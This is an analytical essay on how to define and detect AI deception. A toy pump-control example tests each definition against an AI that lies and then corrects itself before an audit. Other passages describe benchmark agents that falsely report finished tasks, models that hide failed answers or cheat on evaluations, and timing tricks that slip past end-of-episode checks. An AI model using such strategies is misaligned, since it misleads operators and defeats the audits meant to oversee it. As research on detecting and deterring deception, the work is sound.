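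Fallis and Lewis also object to Skyrms's measure of the sender's benefit, which compares the sender's payoff with what it would get if the receiver knew the truth. In one of their games, a female has only two signals. She gets 5 by passing for another type and 2 by sending the other signal, but would get 10 if the male knew the truth. By Skyrms's measure she doesn't benefit from misleading him, although it is the best she can do and the habit will spread. In another game, a misleading signal earns the sender 4, while a signal that conveys nothing would earn 12. The sender is making a mistake, but by Skyrms's measure it benefits, because it would get 0 if the receiver knew the truth. In both games, the useful comparison is with the other signals the sender could have used.

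The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith instead counts a use of a signal as deceptive if it would undermine the signal by becoming more common. At high stakes, an operator who knows the AI's policy will run the pump on hearing "safe" only if the AI lies on at most four in nine faulty days. If it lies more often, the operator stops acting on the signal, so the lie counts as deceptive. At low stakes, the operator would run the pump even if the AI lied on every faulty day, so the lie does not undermine the signal and does not count as deceptive. Fallis and Lewis raise a similar objection, using a game in which a misleading signal could become universal without changing the receiver's response, while an accurate one could not.

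Gregory McWhirter tests for deception by checking whether an individual sender departs from the way the population uses a signal. This works for a liar among honest people, but it would detect no deception among identical copies of an AI that all lied equally often, because no copy would depart from the average.

The definition in *AI Deception* includes the receiver's action, the system's benefit and time, but gives no baseline for measuring the benefit. The survey offers three signs that researchers can use to tell deception from errors that happen to benefit the system. The false signal becomes more likely as its payoff to the system rises, it recurs in similar situations, and controlled experiments show that it changes the receiver's belief and action to the system's advantage. These signs serve the same purpose as intention in the causal definitions, but they require many episodes, so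 a single transcript couldn't show any of them.

### What to compare the observer's choice with

Suppose the pump is faulty, the AI says "safe", and a trusting operator runs the pump. The table shows how much worse off the operator is than in each of the three comparison cases.

| What the operator might have done instead | Loss at low stakes | Loss at high stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Acted on the prior belief | 0 (runs it anyway) | 9 (stops it) |
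| Acted on the message "faulty" | 3 (stops it) | 9 (stops it) |
| Acted after seeing the fault | 3 (stops it) | 9 (stops it) |

The comparison with the prior doesn't count the low-stakes lie as deceptive, because the operator would have made the same mistake without the AI. Its advantage is that an adviser who improves a client's decision without making it perfect isn't counted as deceptive either. But over a long episode the prior goes out of date. If the operator learns about the pump from other sources, comparing their tenth decision with what they would have done at the start gives the AI credit for things it never told them.

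Sobel rejects the prior as a baseline partly because it can leave an agent with no way to avoid deception. For example, an operator might find any message from the AI reassuring, even a warning. If there is a fault, every message leaves the operator's belief further from the truth than the prior, so every message counts as deceptive. None counts as deceptive if the messages are instead compared with one another, because they all produce the same belief.

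If we compare a message with the others the agent could have sent, we hold the agent responsible only for what it could have changed. But it is hard to decide which messages were available. An AI with thousands of sensor readings could nearly always have said something more informative, so almost any summary it gives could count as deceptive, and as damaging whenever the missing detail would have improved the observer's decision. Abdulhai and colleagues point out that some omissions are unavoidable because telling the whole truth may not be feasible. A fair comparison would probably have to be limited to messages of about the same length that the observer could have understood and believed.

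Comparing the observer's choice with the one they would make if they saw the facts requires no list of messages. But with this baseline, the agent can be blamed when the observer won't listen. If an operator at low stakes ignores everything the AI says and runs the faulty pump, their payoff is 3 lower than if they had seen the fault, even though no message could have helped. Ward and colleagues used this baseline in their 2022 test, but compared choices instead of payoffs. Their test avoids the problem by first requiring that the agent could have influenced the choice.

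## Testing each definition on an agent that misleads and then corrects

So far, the pump example has only one choice, and the AI's correction came too late to affect it. A fair test of the definitions needs one choice before the correction and another after it, because some definitions are based on the total of what happens over an episode and others on a single moment.

### The episode in six steps

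On a faulty day, the full episode runs as follows:

1. The pump is faulty, which had a probability of 0.2, and the AI knows it.
2. The AI says that the pump is safe.
3. The operator makes a first choice and runs the pump.
4. The AI reports the fault and shows the operator the sensor readings.
5. The operator makes a second choice and stops the pump.
6. The auditor asks about the pump, and the operator correctly answers that it is faulty.

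The operator's payoffs for each choice are the same as before: 1 for running a safe pump, 0 for stopping, and −3 or −9 for running a faulty one. The AI gets 1 if the operator runs the pump at the first choice, and its payoff doesn't depend on the second. For now the auditor imposes no penalty, so correcting the operator doesn't reduce the AI's payoff.

The results depend on the operator. A trusting operator believes whatever the AI says. A rational operator knows the AI's policy of saying "safe" at first, whatever the pump's condition, and revealing the truth after the first choice.

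Step 4 includes sensor readings because a correction needs better evidence than the lie had. The trusting listener that Abdulhai and colleagues model finds every statement equally credible, so the word "faulty" alone would only cancel out the earlier statement, returning the operator's belief that the pump is faulty from 1.3% to 20%. At low stakes, the operator would then run the faulty pump a second time.

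### Scores that use only beliefs

The trusting operator starts at a distance of 0.8 from the truth. The lie increases the distance to 1, and the correction reduces it to 0. Belief misalignment over the two messages is therefore (0 − 0.8) / 2 = −0.4. A negative score means the AI left the operator better informed, so the AI looks helpful. An AI that reported the fault at once, with the readings, and then repeated the report would also score −0.4.

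Total belief movement, introduced under the name deceptive regret, adds 0.2 for the lie and 1 for the correction, which averages 0.6 per message. An AI that sends a single honest message moves the operator's belief by 0.8 and so scores 0.8. Averaging over messages therefore makes the honest AI look more deceptive than the liar, although the liar caused more movement in total (1.2).

Neither score depends on the stakes. An operator who loses 9 at the first choice gets the same numbers as one who loses 3.

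### The deception incentive at each choice

Ward and colleagues defined the 2022 deception incentive for players at equilibrium, so this test needs the rational operator.

At low stakes, the AI's first message gives the rational operator no information, and they run the pump because running it is still worth 0.2 on average. If they would have stopped it on hearing "faulty", honest reporting would earn the AI 0.8 instead of 1 and change the first choice on faulty days, so the AI has an influence incentive. An operator who could see the fault would stop the pump whatever the AI said, so the AI would have no influence and the choice would differ from the one the operator actually makes. The AI therefore has a deception incentive at the first choice. It has none at the second, where the operator already acts as they would on seeing the fault, but the definition requires the incentive at only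 one choice.

As with Sobel's definition of deception, this verdict depends on how the operator would react to a message the AI never sends. If the operator would have ignored a report of a fault, every policy earns the AI 1, so there is no influence incentive and no deception incentive.

At high stakes, the rational operator stops the pump whatever the AI says, so every policy earns the AI 0 and the test again finds no deception. The test can't assess the trusting operator, who would run the pump and lose 9, because trusting this AI is not a best response.

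The high-stakes result also changes if the auditor penalises the AI whenever the operator ends up with a false belief. Reporting honestly at first and falsely at step 4 would then be worse for the AI than its current policy, because an operator who relied on the second report would end up wrong and the AI would be penalised. But an operator who knew the AI was using the worse policy would act on the first message and run the pump on safe days. The AI now has an influence incentive over the first choice, and the other conditions for a deception incentive follow. The penalty creates a deception incentive without changing what anyone does, because the definition accepts any worse policy that would have changed the choice, whatever makes it worse.

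### Belief and intention at the first choice

The 2023 definition doesn't require an equilibrium, so we can apply it to the trusting operator. At the first choice, the operator falsely believes the pump is safe, according to the acceptance test. The AI doesn't share this belief, since it initially says "safe" whether or not the pump is faulty.

The remaining condition is intention. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test compares the lie with honesty, and counts the lie as intentional because honesty would earn just as much if the operator were certain to run the pump. Ward and colleagues word the condition more strictly, requiring that the agent would have decided differently in that case. Whether this AI meets the stricter condition is undetermined, because the truth and the lie would both earn 1 and nothing settles which it would choose.

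A small penalty for false messages breaks the tie. Suppose the penalty is 0.1 and the AI must report either "safe" or "faulty". On a faulty day, lying earns the AI 0.9 and telling the truth earns it 0. If the operator were certain to run the pump whatever the AI reported, lying would still earn 0.9 but telling the truth would earn 1, so the AI would tell the truth. The AI therefore lies to get the pump running, and it deceives the operator at both levels of stakes.

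If the AI can also stay silent, a small penalty for lying replaces a clear case of deception with an unclear one at low stakes. The operator runs the pump on the prior alone, so silence earns the AI 1, and the AI prefers it to a lie. The operator still runs a faulty pump and, by the acceptance test, still believes that it is safe. But the tie returns, because silence and the truth would both earn 1 if the run were certain.

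The second choice also creates a problem because the short 2023 definition doesn't specify which of the observer's choices it refers to, whereas the 2022 test requires at least one choice that meets its conditions. The operator runs the pump once and then stops it. Someone who knew it was safe would run it both times, and someone who knew it was faulty would stop it both times. The operator's behaviour over the whole episode matches neither, so by the acceptance test they had no belief about the pump, and the AI deceived nobody. The 2023 definition counts the mislead-then-correct strategy as deception only if we assess the operator's belief separately at each choice. That seems the natural way to extend it, but a careless implementation could easily reintroduce the loophole.

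### Payoff lost by listening

Abdulhai and colleagues' 2024 definition compares each choice the operator makes with the one they would have made on their prior belief, and adds up the differences.

| Trusting operator | First choice | Second choice | Total regret | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low stakes | −3 − (−3) = 0 | −3 − 0 = −3 | −3 | Altruistic |
| High stakes | 0 − (−9) = 9 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 9 | Deceptive |

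The definition works well when the stakes are high. When they are low, the operator would have run the faulty pump at the first choice even without the lie, so the lie adds no regret. The correction then keeps the operator from running it again. As a result, the definition classifies the AI as altruistic for ending a mistake that it had encouraged.

Regret works better for ranking policies than for rating each one alone. An AI that reported the fault at once would save the operator 3 at each choice, for a regret of −6. If a developer multiplies regret by a weight *w* and subtracts it from the AI's payoff, lying and then correcting scores 1 + 3*w* and honesty scores 6*w*, so honesty scores higher once *w* exceeds 1/3. The credit for the second choice does no harm in this comparison because the honest AI receives it too. It does harm when someone uses the sign of the total to decide whether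 an AI was deceptive, or penalises only the episodes in which regret is positive.

*ℵ-IPOMDP* (2024), a paper on how agents can protect themselves against more sophisticated deceivers, measures regret at each time step instead. It compares the victim with one who reasons deeply enough to see through the bluff. In the pump example, an operator who sees through the bluff realises that the first message is worthless, but still doesn't know the truth and stays at 20%. At high stakes they would stop the pump, so the regret at the first choice is 9. At low stakes they would still run it, so the regret is 0.

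The paper also suggests a signal victims can observe. They never learn what they would have earned without the false belief, but they can compare the reward they received with the one they expected. A fully trusting operator expects 1 from running the pump and gets −3 or −9, a shortfall of 4 or 10. The shortfall shows that something went wrong, even at low stakes. But an AI with a broken sensor would cause the same shortfall, so one bad result is weak evidence of a lie.

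### Judging each message when the agent sends it

It might be simpler to catch the AI by judging its first message on its own. Sobel's definition of deception does this without referring to the operator's choices. The trusting operator is certain the pump is safe after hearing "safe", and would have been certain of a fault after hearing "faulty". The first message is therefore deceptive, and no later message can change that comparison. The first message is also damaging, because the other message would have saved the operator 3 or 9.

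Sobel notes that if we add stages to his basic model, we have to judge honesty against the history of play as well as the state of the world. For example, if the agent made its correction in step 4 by saying "I have just found a fault", it would describe the pump accurately but give a false account of what had happened in the episode.

Judging each message by its effect on beliefs also classifies too much as deceptive. Suppose the AI says that the pump passed its inspection on Monday and adds, a moment later, that it failed another on Tuesday. The first sentence makes a fault seem less likely, and a different first sentence would have made it seem more likely, so the first sentence is deceptive if we judge it separately. Yet the AI was halfway through an honest explanation. A lie that the AI withdraws before the operator reaches the switch also counts as deceptive. Neither is damaging under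 Sobel's test, provided that we apply it to the choice the operator makes after hearing everything. But to apply it that way, we must know when the operator chose, which judging each message separately was supposed to make unnecessary.

Two recent benchmarks for AI agents handle corrections differently. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gave agents everyday tasks in simulated applications such as Gmail and Amazon, under pressures such as corrupted files and usage limits. A language model then checked each report an agent made against what the agent had seen and done up to that turn. It also recorded whether a later correction resolved each misleading report, and the benchmark counts the unresolved ones as deception.

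In one task, an agent had to forward a return label to the user's friend, but the attachment was unreadable. The agent wrote its own text file, gave it the original filename and told the user it had sent the printable label. If it had admitted this before the end of the task, the false report would have counted as resolved, even if the friend had already tried to use the label. The rule therefore works only when nobody acts before the agent has finished.

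*Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which four AI agents each vote for one of four rooms. Three rooms contain food, and voting for the fourth, the "death room", loses a point. Only one agent knows which room that is. Judge models label each message separately, without knowing when the agent sent it, and a fixed set of rules combines the labels with the facts of the game. A warning doesn't make an earlier lure honest, but a run with both honest and dishonest behaviour can count as "mixed", which is neither honest nor deceptive. The headline figure, that the informed agent behaved deceptively in 73% of 392 runs, might therefore leave out runs in which the agent lured another player into the death room and named the room after that player had voted.

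The game records what a decision-based test would need. Each vote is final once it registers, and the logs show when an agent wrote a message and when another player first saw it. Both times matter because a warning can arrive after the game has moved on. Casey and colleagues classified every run twice, once by what the informed agent wrote and once by what the others received, and the classifications differed in 13 runs. Under a decision-based definition, a correction is too late if the observer receives it after choosing, even if the agent sent it before then.

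### Charging for time spent misled

Another approach that ignores the operator's choices is to penalize the AI for every step during which the operator is misled. Research on deceptive planning provides the necessary mathematics, although there the deceiver benefits from the observer's error. In *Deception in Optimal Control* (2018), an agent's reward depends on its adversary's belief as well as on the agent's state and action. Cao and colleagues use the same kind of reward, L(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁, bₜ), where s is the state, a is the agent's action and b is the observer's belief. A designer could turn such a reward into a penalty.

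Suppose that at each step the AI receives a penalty of *w* times any increase in the operator's distance from the truth since the start, and no credit for a decrease. The lie increases the distance from 0.8 to 1, and the correction comes one step later, so the total penalty is 0.2*w*. Getting the pump running gains the AI 1, so lying lowers its total reward only if *w* is greater than 5.

The required weight depends on what the operator believed beforehand. If the operator's prior probability of a fault were 2%, the lie would add only 0.02 to the distance, and *w* would have to exceed 50. The penalty is therefore weakest when people are already almost sure of what the AI falsely confirms. At low stakes, the AI can avoid the penalty by staying silent, since the operator runs the pump anyway.

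Penalizing the whole distance from the truth, instead of only the increase, solves this. Over the one step before the correction, the penalty is *w* for a lie and 0.8*w* for silence, so honesty is best at low stakes if *w* exceeds 1.25. But this would also penalize the AI for ignorance it did not cause. For example, an honest AI whose sensor takes one step to detect a fault would be penalized 0.8*w* while it waited.

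Both versions, like the penalty that remains under discounting, depend on how long the false belief lasts and not on how much it harms the operator. An AI under either penalty would learn to lie just before the operator chooses and correct itself immediately afterwards.

Since the reward in these planning models also depends on the state, the designer could set the penalty to zero except when the operator is making a choice. The AI would then lose *w* in reward for the lie however long it lasted, and a weight above 1 would be enough to make honesty better than lying. *Deception in Optimal Control* also covers agents that know only a set of possible reward functions, and a designer who is unsure which choices a belief will affect has a similar problem.

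### The verdicts together

The table gives the result of each test on the faulty day. The operator is the trusting one, except for the deception incentive.

| Test | Low stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Belief misalignment | Helpful (−0.4) | Helpful (−0.4) |
| Total belief movement | 0.6, below the 0.8 for one honest message | The same |
| Deception incentive (2022), rational operator | Yes at the first choice, if the operator would act on "faulty" | No |
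| Ward and colleagues' 2023 definition, assessed at each choice | Deceptive at the first choice | Deceptive at the first choice |
| Definition in the survey *AI Deception* | Deceptive at the first choice | Deceptive at the first choice |
| Skyrms's definition, if the AI lies systematically | First message deceptive | First message deceptive |
| Sobel's definitions | First message deceptive and damaging | First message deceptive and damaging |
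| Regret against the prior | Altruistic (−3) | Deceptive (9) |
| Extra distance from the truth, over time | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The survey's definition applies because running the pump benefits the AI and is a rational response to a belief that the AI doesn't share. Skyrms's applies because the message makes a false state seem more probable and leaves the AI better off, and the operator worse off, than if the operator knew the truth. Thormann's definition is missing from the table because it requires evidence about the AI's internal states, which the payoffs and messages don't provide.

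### What it takes to close the loophole

The decision-based tests succeed only because the model includes step 3. If an analyst leaves it out and records only the choice at step 5, the operator chooses with full knowledge of the fault. The deception incentive disappears, the operator's belief is true by the acceptance test, and no message does damage. Regret is 0 at high stakes and −3 at low stakes. Each of these tests then gives the same result as an end-of-episode test.

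This mistake is easy to make because a transcript contains the messages but may not show what the operator did, such as running the pump by pressing a button in another room. Anyone who applies a decision-based definition therefore needs a record of what the observer did and when, as well as what the agent said.

The second requirement is that later benefits must not cancel earlier harm. One way to ensure this is to count each loss and ignore each gain:

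harm = Σ max(0, baseline payoff − actual payoff)

where the sum covers the operator's choices. The result still depends on the baseline.

| Baseline | Low stakes, plain total | Low stakes, gains ignored | High stakes, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator's choice on the prior | −3 | 0 | 9 |
| The operator's choice on seeing the fault | 3 | 3 | 9 |

If the prior is the baseline, ignoring gains only changes the low-stakes verdict from altruistic to neutral. Using the informed choice as the baseline makes the lie count as deception at both levels of stakes. There are then no gains to ignore, because the observer can't do better at a given choice than someone who knows the state and picks the best action for it. A later choice therefore can't offset an earlier loss.

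Work on defining harm has run into the same problem with baselines. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) makes the default action an explicit input, so an action is harmful only compared with a specified alternative, but it offers no general method for choosing that alternative. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) instead uses a default level of utility, partly to separate harming someone from failing to benefit them, and accepts that reasonable people can disagree about the default. It also rejects the idea that harm and benefit are always symmetric, which is a reason to distrust any total that subtracts one from the other.

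At low stakes, one could argue that the AI merely failed to help, since the operator would have run the pump anyway. This argument is weak if the plant installed the AI to report faults, because the operator was then entitled to a report and lost 3 compared with receiving one. The argument is stronger for a system with no such job, such as a scheduling assistant that happens to have access to the sensor and says nothing. The appropriate baseline depends on what the AI is for, which the graph and the payoffs don't specify.

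However, the informed baseline can't define deception by itself. If an AI says "safe" in good faith because its sensor is broken, the operator loses the same 3 or 9. The baseline measures only the loss from the false belief, so separating deceit from error requires a further condition about what the AI knew or intended.

### An operator who can wait

So far the operator has had to choose before the correction. Suppose they can instead wait for it, losing *c* by doing so. The AI still earns 1 only if they run the pump before the correction arrives.

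At low stakes, a rational operator who expects a correction can either run the pump at once, which is worth 0.2 on average, or wait and run it only if it is safe, which is worth 0.8 − *c*. They wait if *c* is below 0.6. At high stakes, the alternative to waiting is to stop the pump for a payoff of 0, so they wait if *c* is below 0.8.

The operator can rely on the correction only if the AI has a reason to make it, and the auditor's penalty provides one. The penalty failed to deter the lie when the operator had to choose before the correction, but any positive penalty makes the correction worthwhile for the AI, and a rational operator who knows this can wait for it. The AI then earns nothing from the lie. It would earn 0.8 on average if it could convince the operator that its first message was honest, but it can't do this within a single episode, because the operator's belief would give the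 AI a reason to lie.

Waiting does little for trusting operators, because those whom the lie misleads most are the least likely to wait. Someone who is certain that the pump is safe sees no reason to. Someone who still believes, after the lie, that there is a 1.3% chance of a fault will give up at most about 0.04 to wait at low stakes and 0.12 at high stakes.

Even when waiting works, the operator loses *c* waiting for information that an honest AI would have given them at the start. An operator who could see the pump would run it or stop it at once, so the 2022 test's comparison shows that the AI's silence or lie changed their choice. Under the 2023 definition, the operator has no false belief, because someone who waits acts neither as though the pump were safe nor as though it were faulty. The 2023 definition seems to use the word "deceive" better, since the operator wasn't fooled, although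 they still have reason to complain.

The AI can respond by making the wait longer. If each hour of waiting lowers the operator's payoff by 0.1 and the auditor checks after seven hours, the AI can hold back the correction until just before the check. Waiting would then lower the payoff by almost 0.7, so the low-stakes operator runs the pump immediately, as the AI intended. If the auditor checks after five hours, waiting lowers the payoff by at most 0.5, and the operator waits. An end-of-episode test can therefore protect a rational operator who is able to wait, as long as the episode ends before the loss from waiting becomes too large.

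## Experiments with agents trained not to deceive or to admit it

The AI in the pump example lies because its payoff depends on what the operator does. A developer could stop rewarding the AI for its effect on the operator instead of trying to detect the lie. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt developed a general method for this in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022), and a 2023 experiment applied it to deception.

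### Rewards that ignore the observer's choice

Farquhar and colleagues call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm on purpose. One of their examples is a person's political beliefs. They stop rewarding an agent for anything it achieves by changing those beliefs, rather than trying to specify which beliefs it should produce.

In the simplest case, the agent's action A affects an ordinary part of the world, S, and a delicate part, Z, and both affect the reward R:

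A → S → R
A → Z → R

An ordinary agent gains from both paths. A path-specific objective rewards it only for the first. The designer chooses a default action *d*, works out what Z would have been if the agent had taken it, and uses that value whatever the agent really does:

path-specific reward of *a* = R(S after *a*, Z after *d*)

The action can still change Z, but the agent no longer gains by changing it.

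In one test, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns a reward of 1. The short route earns 10, but a person is standing in the way, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes them in. If the designer calculates the reward as though the person were still on the path, the short route earns nothing, so the agent takes the long one. But if the agent pushes the person in by accident, it then takes the short route, because it still gains from changes to Z that have already happened.

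In the pump example, the delicate part would be the operator's choice. The AI's payoff depends only on that choice, so once the designer fixes it, every message gives the AI the same payoff. The AI then has no reason to lie or to report the fault. A small penalty for false statements would rule out lying, but the AI would still do as well by staying silent as by telling the truth.

A later correction makes no difference to this objective, as long as the designer has picked the right part of the graph. If the designer instead treats the operator's belief at the audit as delicate, lying still earns 1, because the path from the first message through the first choice to the payoff remains. The AI would also lose any reason to correct the lie, because the auditor's penalty depends on that belief.

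Removing an AI's incentive to influence people doesn't stop it from influencing them as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues also simulated a system that recommends articles to users, who become more interested in whatever it shows them. Path-specific training slowed the change in users' tastes with little loss of accuracy, but their tastes kept changing, and even random recommendations caused some change. Similarly, the method would change nothing in SmartVault, where the AI's reward never depended on the human's guess.

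The method also needs a good model of the world. Beyond a single time step, experiments alone generally can't show how much of an action's effect runs along each path, so designers need a simulation or extra assumptions.

### The 2023 games

*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* compared path-specific training with a method called shielding in two games. In one, the war game, a weak agent defends itself to look strong. Removing the arrow from the agent's decision to the observer's leaves only the reward of 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak. The agent therefore learns the honest policy of retreating when it is weak, and its average reward falls by only 0.1.

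In the other game, the observer bets on a number that is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2. The agent sees the number and sends a signal, and it earns a reward when the observer bets correctly. One time in ten, the agent can earn more if the observer bets on the next number up instead. An unrestricted agent learns to mislead the observer then. The observer still does best to follow the signal, which is right 90% of the time.

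Path-specific training fails here because influencing the bet is the agent's only way to earn anything. Without that influence, every policy is equally good, so the agent learns nothing. An observer who gets no information from the signal would bet correctly only a third of the time, and so would do better with the deceiver.

Shielding starts from a reference policy known to be safe. When training produces a policy with a higher reward, the shield tests it against the 2023 definition of deception in every situation the game allows. If the policy isn't deceptive in any of them, it becomes the new reference. Otherwise the shield rejects it.

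| Training | War game | Betting game |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | Deceptive, highest reward | Deceptive, highest reward |
| Path-specific | Honest, highest honest reward | Not deceptive, low reward |
| Shielding | Honest, highest honest reward | Honest, highest honest reward |

These results show that a developer can use a decision-based definition in training, at least when a computer can check every case. The researchers point out that both games are simple enough to solve without any training, that the observer's policy was fixed, and that checking every case may be impossible in larger problems.

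Neither game can test a timed correction. Each has one time step, in which the agent acts once and the observer then makes one decision, so there is no false belief to correct and no later choice for a correction to improve.

A shield could easily fail in a longer game. If it assessed the operator's belief over the whole pump episode instead of at each choice, it would accept the mislead-then-correct strategy as safe. Because that strategy scores higher than honesty, the shield would then make it the new reference policy. The definition tests for intention by comparing each new policy with the reference, so the shield might go on to accept other lies that worked equally well.

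Later training experiments, such as Abdulhai and colleagues' use of belief misalignment as a penalty, have moved to language models.

### An observer that notices something is wrong

*ℵ-IPOMDP* (*Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, 2026) gives the observer a defence rather than training agents to be honest or to confess. The deceiver reasons one level deeper than the observer, so the observer can't work out what the deceiver is doing but may still notice that the results are odd.

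The paper defines a deceptive policy by four conditions:

- It earns the deceiver at least as much as any other policy.
- Over some set of trials, the victim considers a false description of the deceiver at least as probable as the true one.
- The false belief leads the victim to act against its own interests and in the deceiver's favour, which the paper measures as regret on each trial.
- The deceiver reasons more deeply than the victim, which therefore doesn't detect the deception.

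The second condition suits the pump example well because the set of trials can end before the episode does. A belief that was false at the first choice counts even if the agent corrects it before the second choice. The fourth condition fits the example badly because an operator can be as clever as the AI and still be fooled because they have no sensor.

The main experiment is an ultimatum game with 12 trials. On each trial, a sender has 1 unit of money and offers the receiver a share. If the receiver refuses, neither gets anything. The receiver knows that some senders make random offers and that others try to keep as much as they can. The receiver benefits from refusing a low offer from the second kind, because the next offer may be higher. It accepts any offer from a random sender, because refusing achieves nothing.

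A sender that understands this pretends to be random. It opens with a generous offer, which a self-interested sender would be very unlikely to make, and then cuts its offers sharply. A random sender is as likely to produce one sequence of offers as any other, so the low offers never expose the deceiver. The receiver holds its false belief through all 12 trials, and the sender keeps 40% to 70% more than the receiver expects.

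The defence makes two checks. The first compresses the sequence of offers, as a computer compresses a file, and tests whether it shrinks about as much as sequences from a simulated random sender. A sender that repeats the same low offer fails this check. The second compares the receiver's total reward with the range it should expect. If no familiar kind of sender passes both checks, the receiver refuses every further offer.

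This threat made deceivers vary their offers and give more away, and the ratio of the sender's total reward to the receiver's fell by more than 40%. But against the deceiver with the higher minimum profit, the receiver earned more than the 0.1 per trial it would get from a successful deceiver only at the most tolerant setting tested. At the other settings, both sides lost out. The defence also punished innocent senders, and at the strictest settings it almost always ended up flagging a truly random one.

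A second game comes closer to the pump example. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the same work, describes a game in which two players chose a row and a column in one of two payoff tables. The column player never knew which table applied, but the row player might. In the first table, the column player lost 4 points by choosing one column and none by choosing another. In the second table, these losses were reversed. The deceptive row player opened with a move typical of the wrong table, the column player chose the column that seemed to carry no loss, and the gap between their rewards averaged 7 points.

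Neither player saw any payoffs until the end. The victim's total should then reveal which table applied, so an end-of-episode test run after the victim sees it would find no false belief. The regret at each trial would still show the harm. However, the rules of the game determine when the victim learns the truth, so the experiment doesn't test whether an agent would learn to time a correction.

Hidden payoffs also weaken the defence, because a player who can't see the rewards can't notice a shortfall. Only the check for unusual moves still works.

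If the AI and the operator interact repeatedly, the operator can deter lies about the pump by threatening to stop cooperating. Suppose the operator trusts the AI until the first proven lie and ignores it afterwards. At high stakes, an operator who ignores the AI stops the pump, so the AI earns nothing more. Lying on a faulty day earns the AI 1 once, while staying honest earns it at least 0.8 on average for each later day, so honesty is better if at least two more days remain. At low stakes, an operator who ignores the AI runs the pump anyway, so the AI loses nothing. To punish it, the operator would have to stop the pump every day and lose 0.2 a day on average. The threat also discourages the AI from correcting its lie, unless the damaged pump would reveal the lie anyway.

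### Will a model admit that it failed?

OpenAI has worked on training models to confess after answering. Rewarding such reports directly makes sense because otherwise they can depend heavily on chance. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) tested whether small language models that had already learned to say when an attempt had failed would keep doing so. They gave the models arithmetic puzzles and rewarded only correct answers.

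Across 20 repeats of the same training procedure, the models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but admitted anywhere from 26% to 90% of their failures. In one case, the researchers paused training halfway and continued it ten times from the same state, changing only the random choices that followed. The ten models admitted between 11% and 88% of their failures.

In the 20 runs, models falsely presented between 9% and 28% of their failed attempts as correct, rather than admitting the failure or saying nothing.

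Results were similar for a harmless phrase, "Thanks for the question". When training didn't specify when to say it, its frequency ranged from 0 to 90%. When a marker in the prompt told the model whether to say it, the model followed the rule perfectly at the end of 19 of 20 training runs. Feng and colleagues conclude that behaviour drifts when training leaves it loosely specified, whether or not it relates to failure. They reduced the drift in admissions by penalising models for moving away from their original behaviour on failed answers, but the smaller models then solved fewer puzzles.

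They contrast their subject with explicitly rewarded reporting channels, citing Joglekar and colleagues (2025). Rewarding a model for reporting its beliefs is difficult because developers usually can't see what it believes. Friedl and colleagues point out that rewarding true reports can also get a model to report what it believes. If a football league pays a referee for every call that a perfect video review later confirms, the referee does best to call what they think happened. The league doesn't need to know what the referee believed, as long as it has the review.

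Larger models also give unreliable accounts of themselves. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that all five leading models it tested had cheated on cybersecurity tasks, for example by looking up answers online. When asked, the models both admitted the cheating and called it wrong less than half the time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). NDTV's *Leading AI Models Cheat But Don't See It As Wrongdoing* adds that they often admitted the act but wouldn't call it wrong. For someone deciding whether to rely on a result, the admission matters much more than the moral judgement. The institute doesn't think the models were trying to deceive anyone.

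### Confessing after the user has acted

Feng and colleagues' models admit failure in the same response as the failed answer. Someone who reads to the end learns that the answer is wrong before using it, so they haven't made the misled choice that a decision-based definition requires. If the admission came an hour later, the user might already have submitted the answer.

In the pump example, a confession after the first choice can't undo the loss of 3 or 9, but it can prevent a second loss if it includes the truth about the pump. The operator also learns that the AI lied, which a correction alone wouldn't reveal, and can check the AI's next message more carefully. If the confession goes only to the developer, the operator gets neither benefit unless the developer passes it on.

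Whether confession deters lying depends on whether the AI keeps what it gained from the lie. Suppose the developer gives the AI a reward of *b* for a true account of its conduct at the end of the episode and lets it keep its earlier payoff. On a faulty day, an honest AI gets *b*, while one that lies and then confesses, following the mislead-then-correct strategy, gets 1 + *b*. Lying therefore still adds 1 to the AI's total, however large the reward for confessing.

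If confessing means giving up the payoff from the lie, an AI that lies and confesses earns only *b*, the same as an honest one. But now it has a reason to deny the lie. Suppose the developer catches a false denial with probability *q* and then pays nothing at all. Lying and denying earns (1 − *q*)(1 + *b*) on average, which is less than *b* if

*q* > 1 / (1 + *b*).

With a reward of 1 for a true account, the developer has to catch more than half of false denials, but with a reward of 4, catching more than a fifth is enough. A large reward for confession can therefore support honesty, but only if the AI can't also keep what it gained by lying.

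### A game with two choices

An experiment testing whether agents learn the mislead-then-correct strategy would have to let the observer choose once before the correction and again after it, and let the agent decide whether to correct. The pump example already has this structure. If the operator trusts the agent, the example's payoffs predict what the agent should learn to do on a faulty day under different training rewards.

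| Change to the AI's reward | Best policy on a faulty day |
|---|---|
| None | Lie, with no reason to correct it or not |
| Penalty for a false belief at the end | Lie, then correct it |
| Penalty of *w* times the operator's loss compared with seeing the fault | Honesty, if *w* exceeds 1/3 at low stakes or 1/9 at high stakes |
| No reward for influencing the first choice | All messages equally good |

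The penalty for a false final belief is the most important to test, because the auditor's results alone couldn't show that it had failed.

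## Legal cases where the truth came before the final decision

Consumer regulators have dealt with a version of the mislead-then-correct strategy for decades. A seller uses a false claim to get a customer to write in or visit, then tells them the truth before they pay. The customer's beliefs are accurate by then, so a test applied only at the time of sale would not detect the deception.

A seller can profit from a false advertisement even if the shopper learns the truth before buying. Suppose a shop advertises a half-price laptop that it doesn't have. The bargain would be worth 20 to a shopper, and the trip costs them 5 in time and fares. The shop also sells an ordinary laptop, which would leave them 2 better off after paying for it. A shopper who knew the truth would stay at home, because 2 − 5 = −3. One who believes the advertisement makes the trip, expecting 20 − 5 = 15. When they learn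 the truth in the shop, they can't get the 5 back, so they buy the ordinary laptop and gain 2. They make the right choice knowing all the facts, but they are 3 worse off than if they had stayed at home, and the shop has made a sale.

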